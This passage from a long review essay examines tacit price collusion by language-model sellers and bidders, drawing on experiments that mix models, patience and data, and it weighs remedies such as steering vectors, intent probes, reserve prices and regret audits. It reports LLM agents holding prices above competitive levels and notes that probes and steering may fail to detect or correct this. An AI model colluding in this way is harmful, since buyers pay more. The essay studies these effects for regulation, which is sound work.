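Accidental matching also lacks the incentives that sustain collusion. In the model of Xu and colleagues, a bidder who could see the shared part of its rival's bid would earn more by following only half of it. Once the rival did the same, the best response would be to follow a quarter, and so on until the bids were independent. By contrast, Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs punished price cuts, so neither gained by undercutting the other.

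Critics already think researchers use the word "collusion" too freely. *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025) attacks a study of AI traders for describing collusion while ruling out any agreement, communication or intent. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* instead argues, like Riemer and colleagues, that the law should not extend its tolerance of tacit collusion to algorithms. Even then, a court would struggle to tell guilty firms from innocent ones by their matching bids, since the Ethereum bidders who matched most closely were acting lawfully.

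Eschenbaum's test suggests a workable way to distinguish collusion from shared mistakes. If a bidder gives up its own profit to protect a rival's, competition cannot explain its behavior, whether or not anybody intended it. Two bidders that only make the same mistakes are not colluding in any useful sense, although the seller may still want a remedy.

### Which remedies reach it

| Remedy | Likely effect on accidental matching | Basis |
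|---|---|---|
| Steering away from collusive reasoning | Little or none | Reasoned |
| Probes for collusive intent | None, with a risk of false alarms | Reasoned |
| Reserve price | Reduces the loss if bidders respond to it | Reasoned, with a worked example |
| Second-price auction | Helps with two bidders, hurts with four or more | Reasoned, with a worked example |
| Higher temperature | Lowers the correlation | Measured for correlation, not for revenue |
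| Different models | Removes the correlation | Measured for twenty models in one simulated auction |

Riemer and colleagues built their steering vector from the difference between collusive and competitive reasoning. Bidders can match by accident without reasoning about collusion, which leaves the vector no collusive reasoning to correct, and adding the same vector to every copy would leave the copies alike. A probe for intent would also find nothing, because these bidders don't intend to collude. Activation Alignment, Rose and colleagues' method for comparing agents' activations, might even flag honest copies of one model because they process the same data similarly.

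A reserve price reduces the seller's loss from matching bids only if the bidders react to it. In the two-bidder example, suppose the reserve is 0.5 and both bidders raise any lower bid to that level. Average revenue is then 0.708 with independent bids and 0.625 with equal ones, so matching costs the seller 0.083, compared with 0.167 without a reserve. If the bidders ignore the reserve and their bids below it fail, average revenue is 0.583 with independent bids and 0.375 with equal ones, and the loss rises to 0.208.

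In a second-price auction with two bidders, the seller receives the lower bid. If the bids have the same distribution as before, the average price is 1/2 when they are equal and 1/3 when they are independent, so the seller earns more when the bids match. With three bidders, the average is 1/2 in both cases. With four, it is 1/2 for equal bids and 3/5 for independent bids, so matching lowers the seller's revenue. Second-price auctions also make deliberate bidding rings easier to sustain.

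A seller can protect its revenue against correlation between bidders' values by choosing the reserve price at random. Zhang (2021), in *Correlation-Robust Optimal Auctions*, considers a second-price auction with two bidders and a reserve that is equally likely to fall anywhere up to the highest possible value. If the values v₁ and v₂ lie between 0 and 1, expected revenue is (v₁² + v₂²)/2. Because each value enters separately, average revenue does not depend on how the two are related. For evenly spread values, it is always 0.333. A fixed reserve of 0.5 would bring in 0.417 with independent values and 0.375 with identical ones, so a seller who randomizes gives up revenue in ordinary conditions.

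Sheng and Guo designed an auction that exploits correlation between bidders' values. It treats a rival's high bid as evidence that the winner also values the item highly, and charges the winner more. With language-model bidders, it earned 6.2% more than a second-price auction with a well-chosen reserve. That gain depends on the values actually being correlated. If the bids match only because two copies of a model make the same error, a rival's high bid is not evidence of the winner's value.

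Requiring a minimum temperature may change less than the trend suggests. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 models accept only a temperature of 1, which was also the default at the three other providers in the study. Xu and colleagues' strictest method found no correlation at that setting, so the requirement would mainly affect owners who had lowered the temperature. Those owners may have done so for good reason, because erratic bids cost them money and the spread of the agents' bids rose from 10.1 at the lowest temperature to 18.1 at the highest. Firms that share a secret key could still apply matching shifts to their bids after the models produce them, whatever the temperature.

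Requiring rivals to use different models addresses the cause most directly, but it would not prevent tacit collusion. In Lee's pricing experiment with four sellers and models from four developers, mixing the models did not by itself make the market more competitive. A cap on each model's share of a market would be less drastic than a ban on sharing, and Eschenbaum's 30%, which comes from one industry, could be a starting point. To enforce a cap, a platform would have to make bidders disclose which model they use, because inferring the model from bids is unreliable, as the Ethereum data show.

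## Markets with more, different or untreated agents

Most of the pricing experiments described so far used two copies of one model and applied a remedy to both or neither. Real markets often have more sellers running different software, and some owners will avoid any remedy they can. Giving rivals different models may stop their bids from moving together, but sellers can still follow one another's prices upwards.

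### From two sellers to five

Jussi Keppo and colleagues varied the number and type of sellers in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. Their main agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and played the logit pricing game. Their prompt included a discount factor of 0.95. The agents saw their rivals' prices for up to 100 past rounds. A run stopped once all prices had stayed within 5% of one another for 100 rounds in a row, or after 1,000 rounds. Each market had ten runs.

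The researchers compared every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. But the competitive price falls with each extra seller, so the table also shows how each price compares with the competitive price for the number of sellers in that market.

| Patient sellers | Average price | Above 1.47 | Competitive price for that number | Above that price | Price index | Rounds until prices settled |
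|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.801 | 22% | 1.473 | 22% | 0.73 | 195 |
| 3 | 2.000 | 36% | 1.370 | 46% | 1.00 | 208 |
| 4 | 1.632 | 11% | 1.331 | 23% | 0.42 | 542 |
| 5 | 1.514 | 3% | 1.312 | 15% | 0.26 | Never |

Four sellers overcharged by about as much as two sellers did when measured against the right benchmark. The figure for five sellers is probably too low, because those markets never met the stopping rule, so Keppo and colleagues reported the lowest of the five prices in the last round. The rule is also harder for five sellers to meet, since five prices are less likely than two to stay within 5% of one another.

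The condition for lasting collusion, δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N), applies to any number of identical firms, but all three profits change with the number. Ivaldi and colleagues' threshold of 1 − 1/n for identical products follows because each firm earns 1/n of the monopoly profit by colluding, all of it for one round by cheating, and nothing by competing. In the logit game the products differ, which lowers the threshold:

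| Sellers | Compete (N) | Collude (C) | Cheat (D) | Threshold, logit game | Threshold, identical products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.3 | 33.8 | 41.2 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 12.0 | 25.0 | 37.4 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 8.1 | 20.1 | 35.5 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 6.2 | 16.9 | 34.3 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

All of these thresholds are well below 0.95, so five sellers this patient could sustain the monopoly price if they ever reached it. The condition doesn't cover how sellers find a common price without talking, which gets harder as their number grows. The agents' stated reasons fit this explanation. Agents in three-seller markets wrote about staying in line with their rivals, while those in five-seller markets wrote about the danger of being undercut.

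The condition also doesn't determine which price patient sellers will choose, so three sellers won't necessarily charge less than two. A third product attracts some customers who would otherwise have bought nothing, which raises the monopoly price from 1.925 to 2.00. The three sellers reached that price, while the two sellers stopped at 1.80, below their monopoly price. Two dollars is also a round number that sellers might settle on without communicating, though the experiment can't show that this was the reason.

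A third seller did weaken collusion in Riemer and colleagues' pricing game, as extra bidders did in Tolety's Dutch auctions.

### Pairs that differ in patience, data or software

Keppo and colleagues also studied two sellers that differ from each other. In their theoretical model, sellers use the grim trigger, and collusion lasts only if each seller's discount factor is above the threshold, so one impatient seller is enough to end it.

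Unequal access to data works through detection. If a rival notices a price cut with probability ρ, the condition becomes

δ ≥ (D − C) / [(D − C) + ρ(C − N)].

With ρ = 1, this is the original condition. In the two-seller logit game, the threshold rises from 0.39 to 0.56 if the rival notices only half of all price cuts. The better-informed seller threatens the cartel because its rival may not notice when it cheats.

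The researchers then tried such pairs in the pricing game, and repeated some of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, using five runs each:

| Pair of sellers | DeepSeek-R1: average price | Above 1.47 | GPT-5-mini: average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.801 | 22% | 2.312 |
| Both impatient | 1.472 | 0% | 1.046 |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.619 | 10% | 1.999 |
| Only one sees its rival's prices | 1.576 | 7% | 2.087 |
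| 32-billion and 14-billion-parameter models | 1.775 | 21% | Not tested |
| Language model and Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 1.506 | 2% | Not tested |
| Language model and Q-learning program that is still learning | 1.583 | 8% | Not tested |

Unequal patience lowered the price less than the theory predicts, since an impatient seller should have brought it down to 1.47. In one illustrative run, the patient seller charged 1.653 on average and the impatient one 1.602. The impatient seller would have earned most at about 1.55, but charging more reduced its profit by less than 1%, so it had little chance of detecting the mistake.

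The fall with unequal data was larger than the theory predicts. At a discount factor of 0.95, the threat of punishment should deter price cuts even if the rival notices only one in 29. The agents' behaviour suggests a simpler explanation, that the missing data stopped collusion from starting rather than making it harder to police. In the illustrative run, the seller without data held its price at 1.60 and ignored its rival's attempts to raise prices. The rival gave up and settled at 1.55.

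Pairing models of different sizes hardly lowered the price, although the pair took more than twice as long to settle. In the run the paper describes, the larger model kept its price steady while the smaller one experimented and eventually followed. The larger model then undercut it slightly, charging 1.75 against 1.80.

The low prices against Q-learning programs are weaker evidence for mixing algorithms than they appear. Prices in these pairs never settled, so the figures are again the lowest price in the last round. The researchers had also trained each Q-learning program against another Q-learning program before pairing it with the language model. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that Q-learning programs charge much less when paired with a program they did not train against, even if it is another Q-learning program. The unfamiliar partner may therefore explain the low prices just as well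 as the difference in algorithms does.

With GPT-5-mini, differences between sellers lowered the price, but it stayed above the monopoly price of 1.925. The differences may therefore have increased the sellers' profits. If both sellers charged the average price for their pairing, two patient sellers would earn 23.9 per round, barely more than under competition, because so many customers would buy nothing. A patient and an impatient seller would earn 33.3, almost the monopoly profit.

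The anti-collusion prompt, which Keppo and colleagues tested only on GPT-5-mini, usually pushed prices close to cost. But when only one of two patient sellers could see its rival's prices, the average price was 1.444, near the competitive level rather than cost. Both sellers received the prompt in every test, so the results don't show how a market would change if only one agent followed it.

### Four developers' models in one market

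Lee studied a wider mix of models in markets where four sellers played the logit game for 200 rounds. The models were the cheapest from each of four developers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. All had reasoning set to the minimum, and the prompt was a shortened version of Fish and colleagues' P1. Lee ran each of the 11 markets 20 times and reported results for the last 50 rounds, counting prices as settled if they changed in at most five of those rounds.

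| Sellers | Average price | Price index | Profit gain | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 1.33 | 0.72 | 19 |
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 14 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | 1.78 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 1.03 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 16 |
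| Two Gemini, two GPT | 2.06 | 1.01 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | 1.55 | 0.30 | −0.04 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | 1.55 | 0.30 | −0.11 | 2 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 5 |

Which models the sellers used mattered more than whether they all used the same one. The average profit gain was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in unmixed ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The most profitable market mixed Gemini and Claude, and its buyers were about as badly off as under a monopoly.

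Opening prices explain much of this. Every Gemini seller started at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, both above the monopoly price of 2.054. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds. After that, Gemini and Claude almost stopped reacting. When a rival newly undercut them, they lowered their price in the next round only about a fifth of the time. Markets with Gemini therefore tended to settle at a higher price. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the sellers never lowered their prices from 3.00, which cost them more than half of their competitive profit. The GPT sellers kept making small moves towards their rivals' prices, and two of them in a market were enough to stop prices from settling in nearly every run.

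Gemini did the most to raise prices but gained less from it than DeepSeek and Claude. When two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. Gemini's profit gain was 0.59 and DeepSeek's was 0.87, compared with 0.24 when DeepSeek sellers faced only each other. Across the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Lee compares this to price leadership, in which one firm holds the price up and the others profit by charging slightly less. An authority that looked for the firm leading prices up would therefore find one that gained less than some of its rivals.

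Buyers did best when all four models were present, and this result was nearly identical in two batches of runs collected on consecutive days. The evidence on the two-model mixtures is weaker. None of their effects remained significant after correcting for testing seven mixtures, and the effect of combining Gemini with GPT changed sign between the batches. Developers also often replace small models like these, so the ranking will not last.

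### One seller that breaks away

A market may also contain sellers that don't use AI agents. In *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) study what happens to a cartel of AI agents when one owner goes back to setting prices by hand. They model this owner as a no-regret learner.

Regret is the difference between what a seller earned and what it would have earned by charging the best single price in every round, with its rivals' prices unchanged. Suppose the cheapest seller wins the whole market, costs are zero, and a rival charges 0.8 for four rounds. A seller that charges 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7 earns 1.4. It would have earned 2.8 by charging 0.7 every round, so its regret is 1.4, or 0.35 per round. A no-regret algorithm guarantees that regret per round shrinks towards zero over time, whatever the rivals do.

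A standard method gives every price a weight. After each round it raises the weights of the prices that would have earned more, and it picks the next price at random in proportion to the weights. In Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, the expected regret per round for this method is at most

2h × √(ln k / n),

where k is the number of prices, n the number of rounds and h the highest possible profit in a round. With 20 prices and h = 1, the limit is 0.11 after 1,000 rounds and 0.011 after 100,000. The formula assumes that the seller learns after each round what every price would have earned. The randomness is essential, because an opponent that could predict the seller's price could make it the wrong one every time.

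In the model of Collina and colleagues, N sellers offer identical products at zero cost, the lowest price wins the market, and the monopoly price is 1. The AI agents start from an equilibrium, in which no seller gains by changing its strategy alone. For example, they might all charge 1 and share the market equally, each earning 1/N per round, and threaten to charge 1/N forever if anyone undercuts. A seller that undercut could then earn at most about 1/N in each later round, which is no more than it earned before. If a human undercuts anyway, the agents carry out the threat and the price falls to about 1/N.

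Cleverer threats can keep the price somewhat higher, but not by much in a large market. Say the person who breaks away earns c per round. The rivals' lowest price can then exceed any level p at most a fraction c/p of the time, because otherwise the person would have earned more than c by always charging just under p, and a no-regret learner would have found that out. Adding up these fractions over all levels from 0 to 1 limits the average price to

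c × (1 + ln(1/c)).

In equilibrium, no seller gains by breaking away, so c is at most what the seller that breaks away earned before. The least profitable of N sellers earned at most 1/N, so the limit is (1 + ln N)/N if that seller breaks away. Collina and colleagues prove that some equilibria reach this limit, and that the limit is of the same order when any seller with at most the median profit breaks away.

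If M sellers break away, they also undercut one another, and the long-run price cannot exceed M/e^(M−1), whatever the remaining agents do.

| Number | Highest price after one of this many sellers breaks away | Highest price after this many sellers break away |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.001 |

One independent seller therefore protects little against collusion in a market of two or three. These are worst cases, so an actual cartel may collapse further.

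The price can still stay near 1 in two important exceptions. The first is when the most profitable seller breaks away, because the others may have been tolerating that seller's undercutting all along. The second is when the agents know who has broken away and adjust. They could keep charging 1, threaten only one another, and let the human win every sale at a price just below theirs. Language models read the price history in every round, so they may be able to adapt this way. In Garra's experiment, though, two language models charged less after a random-pricing entrant arrived.

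Collina and colleagues also assume that customers always choose the cheapest seller and that people learn from their mistakes as reliably as a no-regret algorithm. Some evidence from real sellers supports the same conclusion. Lee reports that Assad and colleagues found that margins at German petrol stations rose after both stations in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

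### Requiring low-regret algorithms

Hartline proposes banning pricing algorithms that lack a regret guarantee. This is an agent-side fix for simpler software, whose owner can choose its learning rule. The guarantee concerns swap regret, or calibrated regret, which is stricter than the regret described above. It measures how much a seller could have gained by replacing every use of one price with another.

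*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) gives an example of why the stricter test is necessary. Two sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 collude by charging 0.66. The first can recognise customers who value both products at 0.5 or less, and charges them 0.30. No single price for everybody would earn it more, so it passes the simpler test. But it could earn more by charging 0.60 whenever it now charges 0.66, so it fails the stricter test, which measures swap regret.

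The audit relies on the seller's own records:

1. The program logs how likely it was to choose each price, the price it chose, and its sales.
2. The regulator estimates what other prices would have earned, giving extra weight to rounds in which the program happened to pick a price it rarely uses.
3. The regulator finds the replacement of prices that would have raised profit the most.
4. The regulator doesn't know the seller's cost, so it uses whichever plausible cost makes the seller look best.

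Each seller can pass without knowing anything about its rivals' methods, and the regulator doesn't have to inspect source code or prove an agreement. The fourth step is the weak point because the regulator may not know a seller's cost. In the two-seller logit game, a competitive seller facing a rival that charges the monopoly price of 1.925 would charge the same price if its own cost were 1.53 instead of 1. A regulator that cannot rule out a cost of 1.53 would therefore have to pass both colluding sellers. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) confirms in experiments that a regulator with very limited knowledge of a seller's cost may miss prices above the competitive level. The audit can also fail honest sellers, as it did in Banerjee's test.

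The rule can also fail if only one seller follows it, as Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved. Suppose costs are zero, the cheaper seller wins the market, and the untreated rival picks its price at random between 0 and 1. A price of p wins with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. This is highest at p = 0.5, so the low-regret seller learns to charge that. On average, it earns 0.25 per round, the random seller earns 0.125, and buyers pay 0.375, whereas competition would have brought the price close to zero. If the rival draws its prices from a better-chosen distribution, each seller earns about 0.37 and buyers pay about 0.74.

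Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, replies that this is not collusion, because one of the sellers is doing exactly what a competitor should and he thinks collusion requires both to be complicit. He still concludes that regulators must restrain the random seller too, even if it is merely unsophisticated, and concedes that this may be difficult. The random seller would fail the audit, since its high prices lose sales that lower prices would have won. The objection therefore counts much less against applying the rule to all sellers than against applying it to only some.

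Even universal adoption may not make prices competitive quickly. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that two sellers using common no-regret methods reach competitive prices, but their upper bound on the time this takes grows as k^(3k), where k is the number of possible prices. For 20 prices, that factor alone is about 10^78. Real programs may reach competitive prices far sooner, but the proof does not guarantee it.

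### Who gains by staying untreated

Keppo and colleagues' patience experiment shows how an agent-side fix works when only some sellers adopt it. Telling one of the two DeepSeek sellers to care only about the current round removed a little over half of the overcharge, and telling both removed all of it. A similar instruction had no effect on Fish and colleagues' GPT-4 agents.

Putting the prices from the illustrative runs into the demand formula gives each owner's profit per round:

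| | Rival untreated | Rival treated |
|---|---|---|
| Own agent untreated | 32.6 | 26.4 |
| Own agent treated | 29.8 | 22.3 |

Whichever choice the rival makes, an owner earns more by leaving its own agent untreated. If treatment were voluntary, owners would therefore tend to abandon it, even though the first to refuse would earn less than their treated competitors. In a half-treated market, the treated agent's owner earns 29.8 against its rival's 26.4 because the treated agent charges slightly less, so that owner might wrongly conclude that the treatment raises its profit. The calculation uses one run for each mixed or patient pair, and a treatment that worked differently could change the numbers.

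The random-price example has the same structure. The untreated seller earns 0.125, half as much as its treated rival, but it would lose almost all of its earnings by adopting the rule, because both sellers would then compete. An owner who complains that untreated rivals have an unfair advantage may be wrong about who has the advantage. Even so, a regulator could not rely on owners to volunteer. Steering raises the same question, but Riemer and colleagues' correlations for one, two or three steered agents are too imprecise to answer it.

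### Can an operator choose the mix?

Keppo and colleagues suggest that regulators encourage sellers to use different algorithms. A platform that hosts its sellers' agents could go further and assign a model to each seller. Where the platform doesn't host the agents, a seller could formally meet a requirement to use a different algorithm while copying another model's prices.

The operator would also have to test which mixtures of models help buyers, and repeat the tests whenever a developer updated a model. In Lee's experiment, replacing two of four DeepSeek sellers with Gemini raised the average price from 1.51 to 1.82, so an operator that promoted diversity for its own sake could have made buyers worse off.

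Owners might undo a helpful mixture of models and keep a harmful one. In the market with one seller using each model, the GPT seller earned about 43% less than it would have under competition, so its owner would have good reason to switch models. In the market of Gemini and DeepSeek sellers, no owner would have good reason to switch. If both Gemini sellers moved to DeepSeek, their profit gain would fall from 0.59 to 0.24, and if both DeepSeek sellers moved to Gemini, theirs would fall from 0.87 to 0.72.

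An operator has more control over the data it gives to sellers. Keppo and colleagues present their results on unequal data as support for the US government's settlement with RealPage, which restricted the use of competitors' confidential information. But they withheld ordinary price histories rather than confidential information, and from only one of the two sellers. A platform could hardly justify withholding data from one seller and not its rival, and they did not test a market in which neither seller could see the other's prices.
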